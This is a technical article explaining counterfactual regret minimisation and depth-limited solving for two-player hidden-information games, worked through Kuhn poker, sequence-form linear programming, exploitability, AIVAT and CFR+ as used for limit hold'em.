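# Counterfactual regret minimisation and depth-limited solving in two-player games with hidden information

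## Games with hidden information and what exact methods can solve

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm for computing near-optimal strategies in games where players hold private information, such as the cards in a poker hand. The computer plays both sides of the game many times and, after each pass, shifts towards the actions that would have earned more. In depth-limited solving, the computer searches only the next part of the game and estimates the value of the rest. Researchers have used the two techniques, alone or combined, to come very close to perfect play in one form of poker, to beat professionals in a much larger one, and to play a kind of chess in which most of the opponent's pieces are hidden.

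The guarantees behind both techniques apply to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. In some of these games, such as chess and draughts, both players can see everything, so a program can search forward from the current position. That approach fails when information is hidden, because the right move with one hand depends on how the player would have played every other hand. For example, if a player makes large bets only with strong cards, a sensible opponent folds to them. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that changing a strategy at one point of such a game typically changes the best play both earlier and later.

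Before CFR, researchers solved these games with linear programming, and most of the field's vocabulary and yardsticks predate CFR too.

### The game tree

Kuhn poker, a standard toy example from 1950, uses a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 then passes or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, which ends the betting, or can bet, in which case player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

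The game tree shows every possible sequence of play. In Kuhn poker, its root is the deal, a chance move with six equally likely outcomes. Every later node is either a decision for one player or an ending with a payoff. A history is the full sequence of moves and chance events leading to a node, including hidden ones, so each history corresponds to a single node. Each deal leads to four decision nodes and five endings, so the tree has 55 nodes including the root.

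In Kuhn poker, if player 1 holds the queen, they cannot tell whether player 2 has the jack or the king. Those two histories form an information set, the set of all histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. The game has 24 decision nodes but only 12 information sets. A strategy gives a probability to each action at each information set, so the same probabilities apply at every history in the set. A strategy is pure if it always picks the same action at each information set, and mixed if it randomises.

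### Equilibrium and its guarantee

A cut-down version of Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. Player 2 always holds the queen, and player 1 holds the king or the jack with equal probability. Player 1 either passes or bets one chip. If player 1 passes, the players immediately compare cards. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds.

Player 1 should always bet the king, since betting it never earns less than passing. Let $q$ be the probability that player 1 bluffs by betting the jack. Player 1 then averages $q$ chips a hand if player 2 always folds to a bet, and $(1-q)/2$ if player 2 always calls. Mixing calls and folds gives an average between these two, so player 1 is guaranteed at least the smaller one. This guarantee is highest when the two are equal, at $q = 1/3$, where it is a third of a chip. Player 2's best strategy is to call two bets in three. The jack then loses one chip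 on average whether player 1 bluffs or passes, and player 1 cannot average more than a third of a chip a hand.

These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing their own strategy while the other's stays fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees player 1 at least the equilibrium payoff, however player 2 plays. Player 2 cannot earn more than at equilibrium by changing strategy, and because the payoffs sum to zero, player 1 cannot earn less. This holds even if player 2 is unskilled or irrational. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, and combining player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's from another also gives an equilibrium. The guarantee does not extend to three players, because a change by one opponent can move money from player 1 to the other opponent.

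In poker the players take turns in each seat, so the advantage of position averages out and an equilibrium player at worst breaks even in the long run. But equilibrium play does not always win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Against someone who folds to every bet, the equilibrium strategy in the cut-down game earns a third of a chip, while bluffing with every jack earns a whole chip.

### Exploitability

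A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed strategy. Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against a strategy than it would win against an equilibrium strategy. For player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$,

$$\mathcal{E}(\sigma_1)=\max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)-u_2(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*),$$

where $u_2$ is player 2's expected payoff and the stars mark an equilibrium. The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\sigma_1$ is an equilibrium strategy. In the cut-down game, a player 1 who never bluffs has an exploitability of a third of a chip, because player 2 can fold to every bet and hold player 1 to nothing.

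Papers differ in how they combine the two players' figures. Zhang and Sandholm (2020) report the sum, which they call the Nash gap, in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*. Farina and Sandholm report the average, which is half as large for the same pair of strategies, in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*. A twofold difference between papers' results may therefore come only from this choice.

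The usual unit in poker is mbb/g, or thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand alternately loses the small blind (half a big blind) and the big blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. Any strategy with an exploitability above 750 mbb/g therefore loses more in the worst case than folding every hand.

A win rate against one opponent does not measure exploitability. In the cut-down game, player 1 earns the full third of a chip against an opponent who calls two bets in three, whether player 1 always bluffs or never bluffs. Both strategies are badly exploitable, but no number of hands against that opponent would reveal it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives a more extreme example, a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the stakes double whenever someone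 plays Scissors. Every strategy, including always playing Rock, averages exactly zero against the equilibrium mix of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors.

### Match results and AIVAT

For large games, exploitability is often infeasible to compute, so researchers use matches instead, but the results are very noisy. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at around 5 big blinds. Measuring a win rate to within 10 mbb/g with 95% confidence therefore takes about a million hands, far more than a human can play in a match.

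Burch and colleagues designed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool" described in *AIVAT* (2016), to get more information from each hand. Part of the method removes luck. If the program under test receives a pair of aces, and a rough value function rates that hand two big blinds above the average deal, AIVAT subtracts two big blinds from the result. It similarly corrects for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities the testers know. Each correction averages zero over all possible outcomes, so the estimate stays unbiased however crude the value function is. A better value function reduces the noise further.

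AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program might have held, weighting each by how likely the program was to play it the same way. It can do this because the opponent cannot see the program's cards and so would have acted the same whatever they were.

Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to cut the standard deviation by a factor of three, which lets testers reach the same statistical significance with about a tenth of the hands. Schmid reported a similar drop of 68% in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), over a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a small program played against itself. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the landmark uses, including the tests of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus. AIVAT makes the measured win rate more precise, but it is still a win rate against particular opponents.

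### Three ways to count a game

Reports of a game's size mix at least three counts. The first is the number of histories, or game states. The second is the number of information sets, which is smaller because each set groups histories that a player cannot tell apart. The third is the number of information sets after merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. For example, before any shared cards appear, the ace and king of spades play exactly like the ace and king of hearts. Bowling and colleagues report that two-player limit hold'em has $3.16\times10^{17}$ states, $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets and $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets after merging. The largest count is more than 20,000 times the smallest. Merging suits loses nothing, so the smallest count is the fairest guide to the work of solving the game.

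### From a tree to a linear program

The oldest exact method lists every pure strategy of each player, fills in a table of payoffs for every pair, and solves the table as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In Kuhn poker each player has 64 pure strategies, so the table is manageable. But the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Bowling and colleagues note that Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 information sets, has over $10^{86}$ pure strategies.

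In *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (1996), Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel avoided the normal-form table with a change of variables called the sequence form, which Romanovskii had already proposed in 1962. A sequence lists one player's own actions on the way to some node, together with the information sets where the player took them. The linear program has one variable per sequence, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses those actions. Kuhn poker needs 13 sequences for each player, counting the empty one.

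Two facts make this work. The weights obey simple linear rules: the empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set the weights of the continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. This requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. And the chance of reaching any ending is the chance probability times one weight from each player, so the expected payoff is linear in either player's weights when the other's are fixed. With $x$ and $y$ for the two players' weights, the game becomes

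$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \min_{y\ge 0}\ x^\top A y \quad\text{subject to}\quad Bx=b,\quad Cy=c.$$

The matrices $B$ and $C$ hold the rules about weights, and $A$ holds the payoffs, each multiplied by its chance probability. For a fixed $x$, the inner minimisation is itself a linear program. Replacing it with its dual (the mirror-image maximisation, which has the same optimum) leaves one ordinary linear program:

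$$\max_{x\ge 0,\,z}\ c^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Bx=b,\quad C^\top z\le A^\top x.$$

In the cut-down game, player 1 has four sequences besides the empty one: bet or pass with the king ($x_{Kb}$, $x_{Kp}$) and bet or pass with the jack ($x_{Jb}$, $x_{Jp}$). Player 2 has two, fold and call. With the empty sequences set to 1, the whole program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & z_0\\
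\text{subject to}\quad & x_{Kb}+x_{Kp}=1,\qquad x_{Jb}+x_{Jp}=1,\\
& z_0-z_1\le \tfrac12 x_{Kp}-\tfrac12 x_{Jp},\\
& z_1\le \tfrac12 x_{Kb}+\tfrac12 x_{Jb}\qquad\text{(player 2 folds)},\\
& z_1\le x_{Kb}-x_{Jb}\qquad\text{(player 2 calls)},\\
& x_{Kb},x_{Kp},x_{Jb},x_{Jp}\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $z_1$ is what player 1 earns from the hands with a bet when player 2 responds optimally, and $z_0$ is the value of the game. The solution is $x_{Kb}=1$, $x_{Jb}=1/3$, $z_1=2/3$ and $z_0=1/3$, which matches the answer found by hand. Dividing each weight by the weight of the sequence before it turns the weights back into probabilities. The number of variables and the number of nonzero coefficients grow only in proportion to the size of the tree.

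### Rhode Island hold'em and the limit of memory

The landmark problem for this method is Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game that researchers invented as a test. Each player gets one private card from a full deck, and there are two shared cards and three rounds of betting. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and the sequence form has about 91 million rows and as many columns, which was too large for the solvers of the time to handle.

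Gilpin and Sandholm solved the game in 2005 by first shrinking it without loss. Their method merges strategically equivalent cards, not just those that differ only by suit. *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) proves that any equilibrium of the smaller game carries over to the original, provided that all actions are public and the private signals have an order, as poker hands do. The reduction left about 1.2 million rows and columns, which a standard solver could handle. Bowling and colleagues list the game as having 3.94 million information sets after symmetries are removed.

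Memory limits the size of game that linear programming can solve. The solver needs the payoff matrix $A$ written out, and $A$ can have an entry for every ending of the game. In poker, the number of endings grows with the number of possible pairs of hands, one for each player, while the number of sequences grows only with the number of single hands. One endgame that Zhang and Sandholm studied, which covers only the last betting round of a no-limit hand, has 95,220 sequences and 58.7 million payoff entries. CFR can compute each payoff from the rules as needed, so its memory use grows only with the number of sequences.

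Since 2005, exact methods have solved larger games, mostly by compressing $A$. Zhang and Sandholm wrote a general algorithm that tries to factor any game's payoff matrix into a product of two matrices with far fewer nonzero entries. It uses no knowledge of poker, but poker matrices compress especially well. Once all the shared cards are out, sorting hands by strength arranges the payoffs for a given line of betting into a triangle of wins and a triangle of losses, apart from ties. A few large blocks, then smaller ones along the diagonal, describe that pattern with about $k\log k$ numbers instead of $k^2$ for $k$ hands. In their larger endgame experiments, the matrix shrank by a factor of 52 to 80. On the endgame above, a simplex solver reached a Nash gap of $6.8\times10^{-8}$ big blinds, while a version of CFR tuned for poker reached $2.1\times10^{-4}$ in the same total time, though both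 errors are too small to matter in actual play.

In 2022 Farina and Sandholm used the structure of poker payoffs more directly and solved eight last-round endgames from the match in which the program Libratus beat four professionals. The largest had 479 million payoff entries, and the solver took about two and a half hours on a machine with 32 GB of memory. Without compression, it ran out of memory on an endgame a fifth of that size. They also computed near-optimal strategies that never randomise, and these kept at least 98.26% of the game's value. In the cut-down game, by contrast, player 1 can guarantee nothing without randomising. With hundreds of possible hands, a player can rely on the randomness of the deal by always bluffing with some weak hands and never with others.

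These endgames are only parts of a game, and each starts from an assumed distribution of hands. According to Farina and Sandholm, poker is the only practically relevant family of games known to have the structure their compression needs. Some complete games have sparse payoff matrices without compression. One is a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, with 5.3 million sequences, which Zhang and Sandholm's interior-point solver took 267 seconds to solve.

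The newest exact methods compute better equilibria. An equilibrium strategy can play badly in positions that equilibrium play never reaches, and so fail to punish an opponent's mistakes. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a stricter kind of exact equilibrium, which specifies sensible play in those positions too.

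## Counterfactual regret minimisation, worked through in Kuhn poker

Linear programming runs out of memory because the solver needs the game's whole payoff matrix. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR, which doesn't need the matrix. After each run through the game tree, called an iteration, CFR adjusts both players' strategies at every information set, using two running totals for each action.

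### Regret matching

The rule for adjusting the strategies is older than CFR and works for any repeated choice. Regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by always choosing that action than by playing as they did. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from Rock-Paper-Scissors played for a dollar a round. A player who chooses rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a dollar, so the player's regret is 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock.

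Regret matching gives each action a probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero. In the next round the player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player plays scissors and the opponent plays rock. That round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each with equal probability.

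CFR compares each action with the expected payoff of the player's mixed strategy, not with the payoff of whichever action the player happened to draw. If action $a$ would earn $v^t(a)$ in round $t$, and the player chooses it with probability $\sigma^t(a)$, then

$$R^T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v^t(a)-\sum_b \sigma^t(b)\,v^t(b)\Big),\qquad \sigma^{T+1}(a)=\frac{R^T(a)^+}{\sum_b R^T(b)^+},$$

where $x^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

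### Counterfactual value and regret

CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at each information set, because a large game has far too many pure strategies to apply regret matching to whole strategies. Each copy needs a payoff for every action, and that payoff depends on decisions at other information sets. For example, calling a bet with the queen is worth more if the opponent often bluffs with the jack.

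The probability of reaching a history $h$ is the product of the probabilities of all the moves and chance events that lead to it. Let $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)$ be the part of this product that comes from chance and the opponent, leaving out player $i$'s own choices. If player $i$ takes action $a$ at $I$, its counterfactual value adds up the payoffs of all the endings that could follow, each weighted by these probabilities:

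$$v_i^{\sigma}(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\sum_{z}u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}^{\sigma}(h)\,\pi^{\sigma}(ha,z).$$

The inner sum covers every ending $z$ that can follow $h$ and then $a$, and $\pi^{\sigma}(ha,z)$ is the probability of getting from there to $z$. The counterfactual regret for $a$ in one iteration is its counterfactual value minus the average value of the player's current mix:

$$r^t(I,a)=v_i^{\sigma^t}(I,a)-\sum_b\sigma^t(I,b)\,v_i^{\sigma^t}(I,b).$$

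The formula leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $I$ and treats them as if they had tried to get there. Otherwise, a player who never passed with the queen would learn nothing about how to answer a bet after passing. They might then keep avoiding a good line of play because they currently planned to play the rest of it badly.

The opponent's probabilities have to stay in, because they determine how likely each hidden card is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates this with a test of fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average strategy. The version tested treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely at every decision, regardless of the betting. In Kuhn poker, its two strategies stalled at a combined exploitability of 0.33 chips, while CFR reached 0.009 in the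 same 2,000 iterations.

### The full algorithm

CFR keeps a total regret `R` and a strategy total `S` for each action at each information set:

```
set R[I,a] = 0 and S[I,a] = 0 for every information set I and action a

repeat T times:
    for every I:
        P = sum over a of max(R[I,a], 0)
        if P > 0:  σ[I,a] = max(R[I,a], 0) / P
        else:      σ[I,a] = 1 / (number of actions at I)

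    for every I, where player i moves:
        v[I,a]  = counterfactual value of a when both players follow σ
        R[I,a] += v[I,a] - sum over b of σ[I,b] * v[I,b]
        S[I,a] += (i's own probability of playing to I) * σ[I,a]

return the average strategy S[I,a] / (sum over b of S[I,b])
```

Other rules with a similar guarantee can replace regret matching. CFR+ and its successors change the update to converge faster, and Monte Carlo versions visit only a random sample of the tree in each iteration.

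### Two iterations in Kuhn poker

All totals start at zero, so in the first iteration both players choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and player 2 the jack. If player 1 bets, they win one chip when player 2 folds and two when player 2 calls, an average of 1.5. If player 1 passes, they win one chip when player 2 also passes. When player 2 bets instead, player 1 folds half the time and loses one chip, and calls half the time and wins two. Passing therefore averages 0.75 chips, which is 0.75 less than betting.

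Against the king, betting with the queen averages −0.5 and passing averages −1.25. The difference is again 0.75, as it is for every pair of cards. Player 1 mixes the two actions equally, so betting earns 0.375 more than the mix and passing earns 0.375 less. Player 1 receives each card a third of the time, so the counterfactual regret with each card is +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for passing. In the second iteration, player 1 therefore always bets.

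The same calculation at all 12 information sets gives the following strategies.

| Decision | Card | Regret for betting or calling, iteration 1 | Strategy in iteration 2 | Strategy in iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opens | Jack | +0.125 | always bet | bet 37.5% |
| Player 1 opens | Queen | +0.125 | always bet | bet 75% |
| Player 1 opens | King | +0.125 | always bet | bet 75% |
| Player 2, after a pass | Any | +0.042 | always bet | always bet |
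| Either player, facing a bet | Jack | −0.083 | always fold | always fold |
| Either player, facing a bet | Queen | +0.083 | always call | always call |
| Either player, facing a bet | King | +0.250 | always call | always call |

In the second iteration, player 2 now calls with both the queen and the king, so betting the jack always loses two chips, while passing and then folding loses only one. This adds 1/3 to the regret for passing, bringing the totals to 0.208 for passing and 0.125 for betting. Player 1 therefore bets the jack 37.5% of the time in the third iteration.

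### Current and average strategies

The exact solution to Kuhn poker has long been known. Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 bets the jack with probability $\alpha$ and the king with probability $3\alpha$, and never bets the queen. After passing and facing a bet, Player 1 folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen with probability $\alpha+1/3$. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. With the king, Player 2 always bets or calls. With the queen, Player 2 passes after a pass and calls a bet a third of the time. With the jack, Player 2 bluffs a third of the time after a pass and never calls. At equilibrium, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

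Always betting is far from any of these strategies. If player 2 folds the jack and calls with the other two cards, they win a third of a chip per hand, so player 1's exploitability is 5/18, or about 0.28 chips. This is only a little better than the 0.36 for random play in the first iteration.

The current strategies also tend to swing around the equilibrium. The cut-down game from the previous section, in which player 2 always holds the queen, shows why. Suppose player 1 always bets the king and bluffs with the jack with probability $q$, and player 2 calls with probability $c$. The counterfactual value of bluffing is $(2-3c)/2$ higher than that of passing, and the value of calling is $(3q-1)/2$ higher than that of folding. If player 2 calls less than two thirds of the time, player 1's regret for not bluffing builds up and they bluff more. Once they bluff more than a third of the time, player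 2 starts to call more, and eventually bluffing is no better than passing. Each player keeps responding to the other's past play, but over many iterations their average strategies approach $q=1/3$ and $c=2/3$.

In *Time and Space*, Burch (2017) measured the exploitability of the average and current strategies in Kuhn poker over up to a million iterations. It fell roughly as $T^{-0.80}$ for the average strategies and $T^{-0.25}$ for the current ones. Ten times as many iterations therefore cut the average strategies' exploitability by a factor of about 6, but the current strategies' by less than 2. Neller and Lanctot say the most often misunderstood point about CFR is that the average strategy, not the final one, converges to equilibrium.

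The average has to give more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to reach the decision. In the second iteration above, player 1 never passes, so their plan for answering a bet after a pass has no effect on play. It gets zero weight, and the average strategy at those information sets stays 50–50. The regrets there still change, because their calculation leaves out the player's own probability of getting there.

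### Why the average converges

The proof by Zinkevich and colleagues has three steps. It begins with a player's average overall regret $\bar R_i^T$, which is how much more per iteration player $i$ could have earned with the best single strategy for the whole game, against the opponent's actual sequence of strategies. This is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets:

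$$\bar R_i^T\le\frac1T\sum_{I}\max_a R^T(I,a)^+.$$

We can see why by replacing the player's old decisions with those of the best strategy one at a time, starting from the opening. Each replacement changes the total payoff by the counterfactual regret for the new action, multiplied by the probability that the new strategy makes the choices leading to that information set. These probabilities are at most 1, so the total gain cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets.

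The first iteration in Kuhn poker confirms this. Random play earns player 1 an average of 0.125 chips against a random opponent, and the best response earns 0.5. The difference, 0.375, is the sum of the three opening regrets of 0.125 each. Player 1 could do equally well by passing with the king and then calling. The regrets are then −0.125 for the pass and +0.25 for the call, which again add up to 0.125. Player 1's positive regrets sum to 0.792, more than 0.375, because some of them are at decisions that the best response does not reach.

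The next step shows that regret matching keeps each of these regrets small. In any single iteration, the regrets at an information set average to zero when weighted by the current probabilities. Regret matching makes those probabilities proportional to the positive totals, so

$$\sum_a R^{t-1}(I,a)^+\,r^t(I,a)=0.$$

As vectors, the new regrets are at right angles to the old positive totals, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum of the squared positive totals grows by at most the sum of the squared new regrets. With $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$, that increase is at most $|A|\Delta^2$ per iteration. After $T$ iterations no total can exceed $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$, so the average regret per iteration is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt T$, however the opponent plays.

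The last step connects regret to equilibrium. A fixed strategy earns the same against the opponent's average strategy as it earned on average against their sequence of strategies. (This is why the average needs the reach weights.) The best response to player 2's average strategy therefore earns player 1's average payoff during self-play plus $\bar R_1^T$. Likewise, the best response to player 1's average strategy earns player 2's average payoff plus $\bar R_2^T$. The average payoffs cancel in a zero-sum game, which leaves

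$$\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2^T)+\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\bar\sigma_1^T,\sigma_2)=\bar R_1^T+\bar R_2^T.$$

The left-hand side is the Nash gap. If both average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. After one iteration in Kuhn poker, the regrets are 0.375 and 0.542, which sum to 0.917, the Nash gap of random play.

### The bound and measured convergence

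Combining the steps gives the bound in the original paper, where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them:

$$\bar R_i^T\le\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T}.$$

In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to +2, so $\Delta=4$, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. The bound is $33.9/\sqrt T$ for each player's regret per hand, or $67.9/\sqrt T$ for the Nash gap. The per-player bound is uninformative for the first 72 iterations because it is at least 4 chips, the full range of payoffs.

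Burch proved a tighter bound that weights each group of information sets by the probability that chance allows the player to reach it. The original bound adds up the information sets as if a player could face all of them in every hand, although a player holds only one card per hand. In Kuhn poker, Burch's weighting replaces the factor of 6 with 2 for player 1, who makes at most two decisions in a hand, and with $\sqrt2$ for player 2, who makes one decision in one of two situations. The bound on the Nash gap falls to $19.3/\sqrt T$.

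Rawat measured the actual Nash gap by checking every pure strategy of each player. The table gives all three figures in chips per hand.

| Iterations | Original bound | Burch's bound | Measured by Rawat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.79 | 1.93 | 0.0466 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 0.86 | 0.0244 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.0130 |
| 2,000 | 1.52 | 0.43 | 0.0090 |

The measured gap first fell below 0.01 after 930 iterations but was above it again by iteration 1,000. The original bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 46 million iterations, and Burch's after 3.7 million. These counts are higher partly because the bounds allow for an opponent who picks the worst possible payoffs in every iteration, while in self-play the opponent is another copy of the same learning rule.

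The measured rate of improvement is closer to the theory. Between 100 and 2,000 iterations, the gap shrank by a factor of 5.2, compared with 4.5 under the square-root rule. The faster rate that Burch measured comes from updating the players in turn, as many implementations do, rather than at the same time. In Leduc hold'em, this change alone improved the rate from $T^{-0.52}$ to $T^{-0.66}$.

Under the original bound, the number of iterations needed to reach a fixed accuracy could grow with the square of the number of information sets. In the regular game trees that Burch analysed, the tighter bound grows no faster than linearly. Zinkevich and colleagues found roughly linear growth in practice when they solved simplified versions of limit hold'em with randomly sampled deals.

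### Memory and time

CFR stores two totals for each action at each information set, which comes to 48 numbers in Kuhn poker. The payoff matrix for the linear program has only 30 nonzero entries, one for each ending, so CFR saves no memory in a game this small. It saves memory when each information set contains many histories, as in limit hold'em, where the average is about a thousand. Zhang and Sandholm studied a no-limit endgame with 58.7 million payoff entries, for which CFR needs only about 190,000 totals. Burch points out that a general implementation also needs temporary space for a third number per action, but a poker program can avoid this by handling all the possible hands together as it moves through the betting.

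Each iteration of the original algorithm still takes time proportional to the whole game tree, because a counterfactual value is a sum over every history in the information set and every ending that can follow. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* by Kim and Sandholm (2026) describes an equivalent version that uses the sequence form, in which each player's updates take time proportional only to that player's own tree of decisions and observations. Computing the payoffs that link the two trees can still take time proportional to the full game tree, but for two players this is a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors handle well. In tests on seven games, Kim and Sandholm's implementation ran up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version of CFR in OpenSpiel, a standard research library, and up to 18,889 times faster than the Python version. They note that this speedup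 does not necessarily increase the size of game that CFR can solve.

Linear programming is still better for solving small games very precisely. Cutting CFR's error by a factor of ten can take a hundred times as many iterations under the bound, whereas the computation required by an interior-point solver rises only slowly with precision but steeply with the size of the game. In Burch's worst-case estimates for limit hold'em, CFR requires about $5\times10^{25}/\varepsilon^2$ operations, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in big blinds, and linear programming requires on the order of $10^{46}$ even before accounting for precision. Both estimates are probably far too high, but they show why researchers turned to CFR for large games. Gradient methods such as the excessive gap technique also avoid exponential growth and have better guaranteed convergence than CFR. Burch attributes CFR's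 popularity to its little computation per iteration, low memory use and lack of settings to tune, and considers it a good choice when accuracy of about one part in a thousand is enough.

### More players or payoffs that do not sum to zero

Regret matching still drives each player's average regret to zero in other kinds of games, but low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to equilibrium. A counterexample is a simple game that Neller and Lanctot describe, in which two people choose between a film and a football match. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

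Suppose they both choose the film in odd rounds and the football in even rounds. Each averages 1.5, and neither has any regret, since always choosing their favourite would have earned only 1. But each person's average strategy is to choose each event half the time. If they follow these average strategies independently, they lose their coordination, meet only half the time and average 0.75, so either could gain by always choosing their favourite. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because the players' average payoffs cancel. With three players it can happen even if all the payoffs sum to zero, because two opponents' strategies may be coordinated over time in a way that their separate averages do not preserve. In general, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy.

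Finding a Nash equilibrium would also be less useful in these games. Both people choosing the film is one equilibrium and both choosing the football is another, but they get nothing if each plays their part of a different one. Burch adds that even approximate equilibria are hard to compute in general when there are more than two players or the payoffs do not have a constant sum.

Rawat tried CFR on a non-zero-sum bargaining game with two players. A seller faces a buyer who values an item at either 100 or 200, and can ask for 150 first or go straight to 100. When the chance of a high-value buyer is 55%, the seller should always start at 150. After 5,000 iterations, CFR's average strategy did so only 40% of the time across ten runs, and the players' combined gain from switching to best responses was 23.6. The seller is close to indifferent at 55%, which explains some of the error in the opening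 price. But at 90%, where CFR chose the right opening price in every run, the combined gain was still 7.4. CFR can still produce strong play without the guarantee, as it did in Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em.

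## Limit hold'em: solving a whole game almost exactly

In limit hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. The players bet before the flop and after each stage. Every bet or raise is one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two, and the rules cap the number of raises. The two-player version is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, but it has about $3.16\times10^{17}$ states. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote that probably nobody would ever solve full-scale poker.

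In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced a program, Cepheus, whose strategy for this game has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Merging situations that differ only by a swap of suits reduces the game's $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets to $1.38\times10^{13}$, about a thousand times as many as in any hidden-information game solved before. At four bytes per number, ordinary CFR would need 262 terabytes for its regret and strategy totals. Past experience also suggested that a thousand times as many information sets would take at least a thousand times as much computation. Bowling and colleagues therefore used a faster algorithm, CFR+, and compressed the data to save space.

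### What CFR+ changes

Oskari Tammelin proposed CFR+ in 2014. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) lists four differences between CFR+ and the usual CFR programs. The most important is that CFR+ resets an action's total regret to zero whenever it falls below zero.

For example, suppose a player facing a bet can fold or call. In the first ten iterations the opponent rarely bluffs, and calling earns one chip less than folding. From iteration 11 the opponent bluffs often, and calling earns one chip more. The totals then change as follows.

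| After iteration | Fold, call totals without floor | Next chance of calling | Fold, call totals with floor | Next chance of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0% | 0.5, 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5, −9.5 | 0% | 0.5, 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 0.5, −8.5 | 0% | 0.5, 1 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.5, −7.5 | 0% | 0, 1.33 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0, 1.33 | 100% |
| 21 | 0, 1 | 100% | 0, 1.33 | 100% |

Without the floor, the player keeps folding until ten good iterations have cancelled the ten bad ones. This costs 10.5 chips after the change, compared with 1.33 with the floor. If there had been a thousand bad iterations, the player would keep folding for about a thousand more without the floor, but the delay with the floor would be unchanged. Such reversals are common in CFR because the value of an action depends on other decisions that are still changing.

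The original guarantee still holds with the floor, because a floored total is never lower than the true regret, and resetting a negative total to zero never increases the sum of squares that the convergence proof bounds. Tammelin and colleagues also bound regret relative to a rival who may switch actions up to $k-1$ times. With $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$, this regret is at most $k\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$ after $T$ iterations. Under ordinary regret matching, it can grow in proportion to $T$ even if the rival switches only once, as in the example. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives a more extreme case from a different class of games, in which a good action's regret takes exponentially longer each time to become positive again.

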